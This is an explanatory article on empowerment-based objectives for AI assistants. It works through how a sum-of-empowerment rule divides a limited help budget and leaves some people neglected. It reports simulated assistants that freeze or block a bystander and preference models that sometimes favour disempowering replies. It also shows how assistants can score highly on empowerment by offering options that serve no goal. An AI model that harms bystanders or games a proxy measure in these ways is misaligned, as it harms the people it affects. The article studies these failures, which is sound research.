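# Favoring the people whose empowerment is cheapest for an AI to raise

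## Measuring a person's control, and why an assistant must ration its help

Most AI assistants try to do what a person asks or would probably like. A smaller line of research builds assistants that instead try to give the person more control over what happens next, however they decide to use it. Researchers call this control "empowerment" and measure it in bits.

The aim is harder to pursue when an assistant has more than one person to help. Suppose a public library can pay for ten hours of an assistant's work a week. Ruth and Paul both want help with job applications, benefit forms and letters to a landlord, and either of them could use all ten hours. Ruth learns to use a new website in minutes. Paul had a stroke last year, and learning the same website takes him an afternoon. If the library sets the assistant to increase its users' control as much as it can, Paul's share of the hours will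 depend on how the assistant measures each person's control and how it combines the two measurements.

### Empowerment in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing the mathematics from the theory of communication. An engineer rates a telephone line by its capacity, the most information that a sender can get through it to the other end. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as the line. A person acts, and what arrives at the other end is the state of the world some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

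E = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, meaning how much an observer learns about the resulting state by learning the action. The "max" is the largest value this can take across all the ways the person might choose actions. The formula therefore measures what a person could do, regardless of what they are likely to do.

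Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that when nothing happens by chance, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events open to the person. Somebody who can bring about any one of 4 outcomes has 2 bits, and somebody who can bring about any one of 8 has 3. Each doubling adds one bit, so going from 2 outcomes to 4 counts for as much as going from 500 to 1,000.

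Chance lowers the score. A two-way switch that always works gives its user 1 bit. If the switch does the opposite of what the user chose one time in ten, the score drops to about 0.53 bits. If it does so half the time, the user has no influence and the score is zero.

An option adds to an agent's empowerment even if the agent never uses it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one with a key and one without. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never leaves. In their experiments, though, Yang and colleagues drop the "max" and compute the mutual information for a given pattern of behavior. Papers in this area call that version effective empowerment, and many use it because the true capacity is very hard to compute in large environments.

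### From influence to attainable goals

A person can have a lot of influence over things that don't matter to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built a small example to show how serious a problem this can be. A person has three moves to reach one of four possible goals. An assistant can enable either the routes to the goals or a board of seven switches that has no bearing on any goal.

If the board works, the person has eight choices at each of the three moves (flip one of the seven switches, or none), so there are 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the routes work, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none, so there are 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore enables the switches and blocks every goal the person might have. The gap grows without limit as switches or moves are added.

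Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. Their measure, individual power, is also in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Here g is a goal, which Heitzig and Potham define as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they were after, such as every state in which Paul's flat has heating. The sum runs over every goal the person might conceivably have, whether or not they have it now. C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives more weight to goals the person can reliably attain, and Heitzig and Potham regard 2 as the natural choice.

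Raising ζ above 1 lowers a person's score when her results depend on chance. With ζ at 2, if Ruth can have either of two results for certain, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and she has 1 bit. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, with a different result riding on each of the four faces, she can attain each result with probability ½. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, and she has 0 bits. With ζ at 1, she would have 1 bit in both cases. For k goals that she can attain with certainty, individual power is log₂ k, so in simple cases without chance it agrees with the count of outcomes.

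The two authors object that channel capacity has no clear reading in terms of what a person can get done and ignores human error. Adding options to a menu never lowers channel capacity. Individual power is based on a model of how the person actually behaves, including their mistakes, so it starts to fall once the menu passes a certain length. In their toy example, with ζ at 2, the best menu has about e^β − 1 items, where β stands for how consistently the person picks the option that serves their goal. That is about six items when β is 2 and about nineteen when β is 3. Their model assistant also sometimes asks for confirmation before carrying out an order, because the order may have been a mistake.

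The drawback is that somebody has to supply the list of goals and the model of the person's behavior. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate versions of both, and the assistant would then report a rise in power that nobody had experienced.

The two measures are related, but they also differ outside the switchboard case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches. They ranked the states by empowerment and again by a score that rises with individual power. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An assistant could therefore easily make different choices under one measure than under the other.

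### Why give an AI this aim

An assistant that raises empowerment or individual power has to know what a person could do with more help, but not what they will do. The obvious alternative is to work out what people want and help them get it. In the assistance game, a well-developed version of this approach, the AI starts out uncertain about a person's preferences and learns them from what the person does. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes that people have a true set of preferences and that it can be recovered from their behavior, whereas people's goals change and the same behavior often fits several goals. Raising empowerment or individual power requires neither assumption.

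Developers commonly train assistants with a preference model, a program that learns from human ratings which of two replies people like better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether such models discourage replies that could disempower the user. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies, sampled several answers to each from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a preference model choose among them. It sometimes chose a potentially disempowering reply when another was available that wasn't. The researchers suggest that ratings may capture immediate satisfaction but miss longer-term effects, and they call for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal. Because the prompts were synthetic and meant to provoke the behavior, the result is evidence that it can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

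Ignoring what people want also has drawbacks. Ruth may have no use for most of the options an assistant could open for her, and any hours it spends on those are wasted. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise, in which the assistant gradually learns which goals a person is likely to hold and gives those more weight in the sum.

### Assistants built for one person

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and worked through the idea for a robot with a single human. Empowerment was hard to compute in practice, so in 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues used a stand-in for capacity. They let the simulated person act at random and measured how widely the final states spread out. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate effective empowerment, a method that scales better. The test environments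 in this work were mostly grids and simple video games.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later trained a programming assistant on an empowerment objective, which they believe was a first for language-model agents. They reason that a programmer writing boilerplate has little empowerment, since anyone could predict the next line. Their method takes programs that people have already written, cuts each one at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the continuation is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch that stays above a set level of predictability and then stop, so that the programmer takes over when there is a real decision to make.

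In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer on difficult coding problems, the success rate was on average 192% higher than with an assistant that had received ordinary fine-tuning. The human study was small, and the method measures how predictable text is, which is related to the programmer's control only under assumptions that Ellis and colleagues spell out. Still, the method needed no user ratings and no guesses about what users intended to build.

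Nearly all of this work studies one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues observe that earlier assistants of this kind either served a single user or treated everyone else as an opponent. An exception is *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier account of individual power that considers a whole population. It describes a person's power as the effective number of goals they can achieve.

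### Two people and one budget

An assistant that considers only one person's empowerment can reduce another's. Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been had the assistant moved at random. Across 400 layouts and four types of assistant, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the type. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and worked toward it reduced the bystander's empowerment more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts.

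Sometimes the assistant got in the bystander's way or froze them in place. In one layout, the bystander started the game trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but never did, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. Paul's case at the library is closer to this layout, because he could end the week with no help even though nobody would be obstructing him.

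The natural fix is to include both people in the objective, and Yang and colleagues tried this by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. Of the 106 layouts where the one-person assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. The user reached fewer of their own goals as a result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize" when choosing the weights. These are tiny simulated worlds and a random assistant is a weak baseline, so the percentages will not carry over to libraries or hospitals, but designers there will still have to choose weights.

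An assistant that helps several people needs a rule for combining their scores into one number. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. Suppose one plan for the week would leave Ruth with 5 bits and Paul with 1, and another would leave Ruth with 3 and Paul with 2.5. Under a rule that adds the scores, the first plan is better, 6 to 5.5. Under a rule that counts only the lowest score, the second is better, 2.5 to 1. Both rules use the same measurements, so better measurement would not settle which one to use.

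The simplest candidate is the sum rule, which adds everyone's bits with equal weight and maximizes the total. It also has some claim to fairness, since a bit counts the same whoever gains it. Heitzig and Potham instead use a rule that favors people who have little power.

The choice of rule would matter less if help were unlimited. A language model can talk with many people at once, but each hour of computing costs money, a robot can be in only one room at a time, and human staff often have to check the work. An assistant's help budget is the amount of help it has to divide, which is ten hours at the library. A person's gain per unit of help is how many bits their measured control rises with one more unit. If another hour would add half a bit for Ruth and a tenth of a bit for Paul, her gain per unit is five times his. Under the sum rule, the assistant gives Ruth x hours and Paul the rest,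 choosing x to maximize E(Ruth, x) + E(Paul, 10 − x), so each hour tends to go to whoever gains more from it.

Adding the two terms assumes that one of Ruth's bits is worth the same as one of Paul's. Philosophers and economists have long disputed such comparisons between people. Heitzig and Potham aim for comparability by scoring every goal as a probability between 0 and 1, but a shared scale does not show that equal scores matter equally to the people who have them.

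## How an assistant that maximizes total empowerment divides its help

An assistant that follows the sum rule divides its hours to maximize users' total number of bits. To do this, it needs the number of bits each user would have after one hour of help, after two hours, and so on. Users' scores rise at different speeds for many reasons, such as how quickly they learn, but the reasons don't change the arithmetic.

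### Where the next hour goes

When an assistant divides its hours between two users, A and B, it can raise the total score by moving a minute from B to A whenever that minute would add more to A's score than to B's. It can keep doing this until a minute would add the same amount to either score or B has no minutes left.

Write Eᵢ(xᵢ) for the bits that person i has after xᵢ hours of help. The gain per unit of help is the slope of this curve, Eᵢ′(xᵢ). At the best division there is a number λ (lambda) such that:

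Eᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for everyone who gets help

Eᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for everyone who gets none

Everyone who gets help gains the same amount per hour from their last minutes of it, and the people who get none would gain no more than that per hour from their first minutes. This shared rate, λ, is also the rate at which total empowerment would rise if the library bought a little more of the assistant's time.

A person is cheap to empower if the next unit of the assistant's help would empower them more than it would empower other people. Because the gain often shrinks as help accumulates, someone may meet this condition for the first two hours of help but not for the third.

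The condition above identifies the best division only under certain assumptions. *Noisy-interference Sum-rate Capacity of Parallel Gaussian Interference Channels* (2009), a paper on dividing transmission power among channels, gives two assumptions for a similar condition. The channels must be independent, and the capacity of each must be concave in its power, so each extra unit of power adds no more capacity than the one before. For the library, the equivalent assumptions are that an hour spent on A does not change B's score and that nobody's gain per hour rises as they get more help.

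The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose B gains nothing from his first three hours, because he spends them learning to log in, and then gains 3 bits in the fourth. A gains 0.4 bits in every hour. An assistant that looks only one hour ahead will give A all ten hours and add 4 bits to the total. If it gave B four hours and A six, it would add 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 bits. The sum rule therefore favors helping B, but an assistant that applied it one hour at a time would never do so.

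When Heitzig and Potham discuss splitting resources between two people, they assume that both turn resources into power in the same way. If each extra unit of help adds less power than the one before, the sum rule gives two such people equal shares. If each unit adds the same amount, every split gives the same total. If each unit adds more than the one before, the assistant gives everything to one of them, even though the two are alike. Except in that last case or when splits tie, the assistant neglects someone only if people differ in where they start or in how much they gain.

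### Example 1: each hour adds the same number of bits

A and B each start with 1 bit of empowerment. A gains 0.4 bits from each hour of help and B gains 0.1, and the assistant has ten hours.

A's gain per hour never drops, so it stays above B's, and the assistant gives A all ten hours. A finishes with 5 bits and B with 1, for a total of 6. An equal split would leave A with 3 bits and B with 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Each hour moved from A to B lowers the total by 0.3 bits.

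When gains per hour are constant, the person who gains more gets the whole budget, however small the difference and however large the budget. If B gained 0.39 bits an hour, ten hours would be worth 3.9 bits to him and 4 bits to A, so A would still get all ten.

Constant gains in bits are a strong assumption, because each bit doubles the number of outcomes a person can bring about. In this example, A goes from 2 outcomes to 32. Heitzig and Potham mention that the assumption would be plausible if the resource were money and a person could pay others to make independent choices in their favor. This is because, by one of the axioms behind their measure, a person's power across two situations that don't affect each other is the sum of their power in each. A helper who can settle one separate yes-or-no matter the way the person wants adds 1 bit. Ten such helpers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or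 10 bits, and the tenth adds as much as the first.

The library's assistant would be in a similar position if it spent each hour on a separate problem, such as a benefit form and then a letter to the landlord. The gains would start to shrink when the problems overlapped, since a second letter to the same landlord about the same repair probably adds little to what the first one made possible.

### Example 2: each hour adds outcomes

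Suppose instead that each hour of help adds a fixed number of new outcomes. A can already bring about 64 outcomes and gains 32 more an hour. B can bring about 4 and gains 1 an hour. A therefore starts with 6 bits of empowerment and B with 2. Each person can bring about any of their outcomes with certainty, so empowerment and individual power are equal if each outcome counts as one possible goal.

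A person with n outcomes who gains r an hour has log₂(n + rx) bits after x hours. The slope of that curve is:

gain per hour = 1 / [(n/r + x) ln 2]

The formula depends on a person's outcomes and rate only through n/r, the number of hours it would take to build up their present outcomes at their current rate. This is 64/32 = 2 hours for A and 4/1 = 4 hours for B. The gain from the next hour is larger when n/r is lower.

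At the best division, everyone who gets help has the same gain, so n/r + x must be the same number for all of them. Call that number the level. Each person then gets:

hours = max(0, level − outcomes/rate)

The assistant sets the level so that the hours it gives A and B add up to its budget. With a budget of 2 hours, the level is 4. A gets 4 − 2 = 2 hours and B gets 4 − 4 = 0, so A ends with 128 outcomes (7 bits) and B stays at 4 outcomes (2 bits). With a budget of 10 hours, the level is 8. A gets 6 hours and B gets 4, so A ends with 256 outcomes (8 bits) and B with 8 outcomes (3 bits).

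The table gives those two results along with three variations.

| Outcomes gained per hour (A, B) | Budget | Hours for A | Hours for B | Final bits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 1 | 2 hours | 2 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| 32, 1 | 10 hours | 6 | 4 | 8, 3 |
| 32, 1 | 100 hours | 51 | 49 | 10.73, 5.73 |
| 32, 0.2 | 10 hours | 10 | 0 | 8.58, 2 |
| 1, 1 | 10 hours | 0 | 10 | 6, 3.81 |

In the first three rows, a larger budget brings the hours closer to an equal split. Once B starts getting help, the assistant divides every further hour evenly between the two. But the gap between them grows from 4 bits to 5 while only A gets help, and it stays at 5 because from then on A always has 32 times as many outcomes as B.

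With ten hours, the sum rule's best division also produces little more than an equal split. The best division yields a total of 11 bits, and five hours each yields 10.98. In Example 1, an equal split reduced the total by a quarter, from 6 bits to 4.5. A designer who wants to share help equally could only tell how much this would lower the total by finding out how people's gains change with more help.

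The fourth row shows that shrinking gains do not guarantee help for everyone. If B needs five hours to gain one outcome, his n/r is 20 hours, and he gets nothing until the budget passes 18 hours. Extra users can also leave B without help. If five people like A come to the library instead of one, at the original rates, each gets 2 hours of help before B gets any, which uses up the ten hours. B now gets no help, although his needs and abilities are the same as before.

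In the last row, A and B gain outcomes at the same rate, and B gets all ten hours. Because the measure is logarithmic, each hour goes to the person whose outcomes grow by the largest proportion, and one new outcome is a larger proportional gain for B, who has 4, than for A, who has 64. A would get no help until the budget passed 60 hours. So the sum rule does not always favor people who are already better off. A starts with 16 times as many outcomes as B, so she gets the first hour only if she gains more than 16 times as many outcomes per hour.

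### Water-filling

Engineers call the formula in Example 2 water-filling. They have long used it to divide a transmitter's power among channels, some noisier than others, so that together the channels carry as much information as possible.

The name comes from picturing the solution as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. Each section of the floor is one channel, its height is the channel's noise, and the water is the power. The water settles at a single level, so the lowest sections hold the most, and any section whose floor is above the surface stays dry. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, gives an example with floors at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and one unit of water. The three sections take 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133 units, which brings the surface to about 1.333 in all of them.

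*Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) derives the rule with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximizing something under a fixed budget. It adds λ times the unused power to the total capacity. Setting the derivative with respect to each channel's power to zero shows that power plus noise, in suitable units, is the same for every channel in use. This λ plays the same role as the one in the library's problem.

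To see the correspondence, compare a channel with a person. A channel with power P and noise N has a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + P/N). A person in Example 2 has:

log₂(n + rx) = log₂ n + log₂(1 + x/(n/r))

The first term on the right is the person's empowerment before any help, and no division of the hours can change it. The second term has the same form as the channel's capacity, with hours in place of power and n/r in place of noise. The factor of ½ is the same for every channel, so it doesn't affect the division.

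The resemblance arises because empowerment is itself a channel capacity. For channels that don't interfere with one another, the total capacity is the sum of the separate capacities. Tse and Viswanath's textbook *Fundamentals of Wireless Communication* explains that coding across all the sub-channels at once cannot raise the reliable rate above what separate coding achieves. When people do not affect one another, the sum of their empowerment is therefore the capacity of one large channel from everybody's actions to everybody's futures, and an assistant following the sum rule tries to maximize that capacity.

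Xie's lecture *Parallel Gaussian Channels* summarizes one consequence as "very noisy channels are abandoned". It introduces the problem with a Christmas shopper who has a fixed budget and many gifts to choose from, but gets less from each further copy of the same gift. The best plan is to spend more on the cheaper gifts and nothing on any gift whose unit price is above a certain level. Price is perhaps a better comparison than noise for the library, because what a person would get from their first hour depends on how much help it takes to make a noticeable difference to what they can already do.

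The comparison with noise can mislead. The formula treats a person who gains outcomes slowly the same as one who already has a lot of them, since either can have a high n/r. In the fourth row of the table, the person who gets no help gains outcomes slowly, and in the fifth she is already well off.

Real options are also finite, whereas the curve in Example 2 rises without limit. Engineers face a similar limit when a transmitter can send only a fixed set of symbols. With two symbols, for example, a channel can carry at most 1 bit per use. *Design of Polar Codes for Parallel Channels with an Average Power Constraint* (2019) plots the best division of power between two such channels, one with twice the signal strength of the other. When total power is low, the stronger channel gets all of it, and the weaker one starts to get some when the stronger one begins to saturate. If A's score had a ceiling,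 B would begin to get help as A approached it, after a wait that depended on the ceiling's height.

Giving a channel no power harms nobody, because all the channels usually serve the same sender and receiver. Dividing help among people is more like running a mobile network, where each channel leads to a different phone. A scheduler that maximizes total traffic sends to whoever has the best signal at that moment, so customers at the edge of the cell may wait a long time. Engineers have therefore developed other schedulers that divide traffic more fairly but carry less in total.

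### An experiment with the sum of two scores

Yang and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the sum rule on an assistant. In most of their layouts, though, they tested assistants that served only the user. The harm to the bystander depended on the assistant's abilities and goal.

Assistants with more abilities did not always harm the bystander more often. When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, the bystander lost empowerment in 43% of layouts if the assistant could only push boxes next to it, 56% if it could also pull them, and 31% if it could move any box from anywhere. The rate was 27% when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. It was 96% for assistants that had the same power to freeze but inferred the user's goal and worked toward it. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference.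 The empowerment-maximizing assistants already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when they computed the user's score, so they had less reason to stop it from moving.

The joint objective is the sum rule applied to two people. It raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where the one-person assistant had reduced it. Yang and colleagues tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The user did worse, but the bystander reached more goals than before, which partly offset the user's loss. In one layout they show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that moved at random.

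An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), describes the aim in terms of caregiving, where an assistant may share a home with a patient, relatives and professional carers. It reports extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The later results are more modest, since they include a loss to the user and layouts with no significant change.

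The experiment supports only the conclusion that counting a second person in the objective can change how an assistant treats them. It does not test what happens when one person is harder to help. The user and the bystander had the same kinds of moves and planned their routes in the same way, and the design did not make a step of the assistant's time worth more to either of them. The assistant's time was limited to 50 steps per round, and the positions of the boxes must have made one person easier to help than the other in some layouts. But Yang and colleagues did not vary that difference or report whether the assistant neglected the person who was harder to help. A direct test might make the boxes around one person take the assistant one step to move and the boxes around the other take five.

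The measure also counted only how much a person's next move affected where they would be three steps later. An assistant could score well by giving people room to walk around, which may have little to do with whether they reach a goal.

Yang and colleagues credit the joint objective to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, but those researchers used something different. Their joint empowerment is a single channel capacity, running from the combined actions of all the agents to the next state:

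E_joint = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′)

Two people's joint empowerment can differ from the sum of their individual empowerment. If a door opens only when both press their buttons together, they can jointly choose whether it is open or closed, which is 1 bit. If each person can only assume that the other presses half the time, each has about 0.32 bits alone, and the sum is 0.64. The joint figure also doesn't show who holds the control. It is 8 bits if A can choose among 256 outcomes and B has no influence, and it is 8 bits if each can independently choose among 16. The plain sum is 8 bits in both cases too, but it is calculated from a separate score for each person, which a designer could inspect or weight differently.

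Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted teams of artificial agents to cope better when a teammate changed its behavior, so they added empowerment to the reward for the team's task. The teams learned faster and scored higher in simulations that included covering landmarks and passing messages. These results have no bearing on how an assistant would share its time among people.

### Getting no help and losing control

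In Example 1, B starts and ends with 1 bit. He is neglected, meaning that he gets little or none of the help budget because others gain more from it. He is no worse off than he would be without an assistant, but he has half a bit less than he would under an equal split.

An assistant can also take away control that a person already has, for instance by occupying the square a bystander is trying to reach, as one of Yang and colleagues' assistants did. This can't happen in the library's problem, because nobody can get fewer than zero hours, but the sum rule itself allows it. If an action adds 1.1 bits to A's score and takes 1 bit from B's, the assistant will do it because the total goes up. Suppose the assistant in Example 1 could also transfer what B already has to A at the same rates. B's 1 bit is what ten hours of help would give him, and ten more hours would add 4 bits to A's score, so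 the assistant would make the transfer, leaving A with 9 bits and B with none.

A designer could prevent this by forbidding any action that leaves a person with less control than they started with. This limit would not stop neglect, because the original division in Example 1, which gives all ten hours to A, already satisfies it.

The rates that Yang and colleagues report combine neglect with active harm. Their baseline is a random assistant, and one that can move any box will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the box in place counts as having reduced the bystander's empowerment. If they had compared it with an assistant that did nothing, they would have found no loss in that layout. But most of their procedure for generating the 400 layouts makes neglect harder to find. It puts boxes next to the user and keeps the other boxes away from the bystander's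 shortest path, so the bystander usually needs less help.

Outside a simulation, people the assistant neglects can lose empowerment if they want the same things as the people it helps. If A and B both apply for one vacant flat, each hour the assistant spends on A's application lowers B's chance of getting it. Their scores are then no longer independent, and B can end the week with less control than he began with, although the assistant never did anything to him. Under the sum rule, the assistant subtracts B's loss from A's gain and keeps helping A as long as the difference is larger than what the hour would add elsewhere.

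## What makes some people cheaper to empower than others

How easily an assistant can empower somebody depends partly on that person, but also on the kind of help, how the assistant models the person, what the measure of empowerment counts, and how far ahead the assistant plans. If a designer changes any of these, the assistant may begin to favor a person it used to neglect, even though nobody's needs or abilities have changed.

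### What a person can already do

Suppose again that A can bring about any one of 64 outcomes and B any one of 4. The assistant finds four evening courses for each of them, and each course adds one outcome they could choose instead of the others. B goes from 4 outcomes to 8 and gains 1 bit, while A goes from 64 to 68 and gains about 0.09 bits. As in Example 2, adding the same number of outcomes for each person raises empowerment more for the one who started with fewer.

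Now suppose the assistant gets each of them a bus pass, so they can do anything on their list either in their own town or in the next one. B goes from 4 outcomes to 8 again, but A goes from 64 to 128, and both gain exactly 1 bit. When help multiplies what people can already do, a person with few outcomes is no easier to empower than anyone else. If B's pass takes longer to arrange, he is harder to empower than A, even though he started with fewer outcomes.

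Help that saves time favors people who already have many options. If the assistant does an hour of paperwork for each person, each can use that hour to choose from their list a second time. As long as the two choices don't affect each other, A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations and B has 4 × 4 = 16, so A gains 6 bits and B gains 2. The switchboard that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe works the same way. With m switches and T moves, its capacity is T log₂(m + 1), so one more move adds 3 bits when there are seven switches and only 1 bit when there is one.

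| What the help does | A's gain (starts with 64) | B's gain (starts with 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds four outcomes | 0.09 bits | 1 bit |
| Doubles the outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Allows one more choice from the same list | 6 bits | 2 bits |

Much help works only if the person already has something to use it with. An online booking service may double the options of someone with a laptop and a bank card but do nothing for someone with neither. A designer therefore can't conclude that someone is easy to empower just because they have few options.

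### How the assistant models the person

The measure of individual power accounts for people's mistakes, so a person's score depends on β, Heitzig and Potham's number for how consistently that person picks the option that serves their goal. A person with β = 0 picks at random.

If each of k options serves a different goal, the chance that the person picks the right one is:

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

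Their individual power is then log₂ k + ζ log₂ C. As the menu gets longer, the first term rises, because the person could attain more goals, and the second falls, because they make more mistakes. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best length:

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ at 2, a person with a β of 2 does best with about 6 options, which give them 1.09 bits, and a person with a β of 4 does best with about 54, which give them 3.80 bits. The table shows what happens when an assistant gives each of them the other's menu. The percentages are the chances that the person gets what they want.

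| | 6 options | 54 options |
|---|---|---|
| Person whose β is 2 | 1.09 bits (60%) | −0.31 bits (12%) |
| Person whose β is 4 | 2.33 bits (92%) | 3.80 bits (51%) |

Suppose Paul's β is 4, but the assistant models it as 2 because it last watched him when the library's website was new to him. It offers him 6 options and leaves him with 2.33 bits, when he could have had 3.80. Overestimating β also does harm. A person whose β is 2 would get the right result from the long menu only 12% of the time, and their score would drop below zero.

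When the assistant has limited hours, underrating Paul also affects whether he gets help at all. Suppose an hour of work would extend his menu from two options to six. At his true β of 4, that would add 1.38 bits, but at the modeled β of 2, the assistant estimates only 0.46 bits, a third of the real gain. If an hour would add 1 bit for Ruth, this error leads an assistant following the sum rule to help her, although the hour would have done more for Paul.

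The error may also be hard to correct. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could estimate β by observation, and cite a study that classified people's mental workload from brain recordings. But an assistant that neglects Paul has few chances to see him choose. It also needs some idea of what he was trying to do to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice, and this approach is meant to avoid guessing at people's goals. Someone with unusual goals could easily look careless. Heitzig and Potham also sketch a fuller model in which people sometimes act out of habit. An assistant that thinks Paul mostly follows habit will expect him to make little use of anything new.

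β can also change with the situation, and this gives the assistant another way to help. Suppose a person with a β of 2 already has the best menu of six options. A seventh would add nothing. If the assistant instead rewrote the six in plainer language, and this raised the person's β to 3, their power would go from 1.09 to 1.94 bits. An assistant that can only add options would find this person expensive, but one that can also make them clearer might find the same person cheap.

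### What the measure counts

Some people also take little effort to empower because the assistant can raise their score in ways that don't matter to them. Suppose Ruth has seven lamps at home, and the assistant can spend an hour connecting them to her phone. She could then switch each one on or off remotely, which gives her 128 combinations and adds 7 bits. The same hour spent on Paul's housing application might give him five possible outcomes instead of four, which adds about 0.32 bits. An assistant that maximizes total empowerment will therefore connect the lamps.

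The switchboard example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is one case of a general result. In environments like theirs, an assistant that maximizes empowerment will prefer the switches whenever there is at least one more switch than there are goals. They expect this condition to be common because people's goals are coarse compared with the world. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies. They also consider whether a person could use the otherwise useless switches to signal a goal. With four goals, the signal could convey at most 2 bits, far less than the board's score of 9 bits.

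Empowerment also misses a kind of help that matters a lot to some people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that, 90% of the time, delivers the one the user is pursuing. They then swap the connections, so that pursuing either goal can only deliver the other. An observer could still learn as much about which goal the user was pursuing (0.9 bits), but the user never gets it. They note that Reddy and colleagues (2022) had found a similar problem with assistive interfaces, where randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change how much information flows from the user's commands to the next state.

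Channel capacity has the same property, since swapping the results of two actions doesn't change how many results a person could bring about. This puts anyone who needs an explanation at a disadvantage. If Paul has all the right buttons in front of him but doesn't know what they do, an hour spent explaining them doesn't raise his empowerment, because the measure is calculated as if he already used every button in the best possible way. The same hour would raise his individual power, because he would be more likely to achieve his goals, so how easy he is to empower depends on the measure.

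Individual power has a related weakness, because the score depends on the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham point out that a list may split some goals into many more variations than others. If it contains one goal about a heated flat and 200 about which song is playing, a music app is worth up to 7.6 bits to someone who has nothing else. They suggest a designer could avoid choosing a list by making every possible state of the world a goal. But then each combination of Ruth's lamps would count as a separate goal, and connecting them would look worthwhile again.

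Designers can check for worthless bits by looking at how often people succeed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a test that needs two figures from a system's logs: how often users attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals an average session satisfies, intended or not. If there are four goals and each session satisfies exactly one, the success rate by chance would be 25%. When users succeed 90% of the time, their goals and the results share at least 1.37 bits of information. When they succeed 25% of the time, this lower bound is zero. Designers must also check the success rate itself, because the bound is 0.42 bits when users never succeed. The researchers recommend using the test only for monitoring, since a system rewarded for its own score could learn to distort it.

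### How far ahead the assistant plans

Teaching someone a skill can reduce the time it takes to help them later. Suppose A and B get new forms and letters every week, and the assistant has ten hours a week to help them. Each hour adds 0.4 bits of empowerment for A or 0.1 for B. The assistant could also spend five hours teaching B, which would add nothing at the time, but every later hour of help would then add 0.5 bits for him.

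In the first week, teaching B and then helping him adds 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits, whereas helping A adds 4. Over two weeks the totals are 7.5 and 8, and over three weeks they are 12.5 and 12. An assistant will therefore help only A if it plans two weeks ahead, but will teach and help only B if it plans three weeks ahead. If the arrangement continues indefinitely, teaching B is worthwhile as long as the assistant values a bit next week at more than 0.6 of a bit this week. Heitzig and Potham's objective includes a discount of this kind. They expect it to lead an assistant to teach people useful skills, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof.

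Learning can also turn a small difference between people into a large one. Suppose A gains 0.40 bits an hour and B gains 0.39, a gap that could easily be measurement error, and each hour of help raises the recipient's rate by 0.01. An assistant that always helps whoever currently gains more gives the first ten hours to A, whose rate reaches 0.50 while B's stays at 0.39. If B had received those hours instead, his rate would have reached 0.49 and he would now gain more per hour than A.

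Some help has the opposite effect, because people don't learn from work they hand over. If the assistant always writes Paul's letters, he may have plenty of control while it is available but very little when it isn't. Heitzig and Potham propose that a designer could guard against this by having the assistant's world model include a small chance, at every step, that the assistant stops working. Skills that Paul would keep after a breakdown then count for more than services he would lose.

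### Who gains most from AI at work

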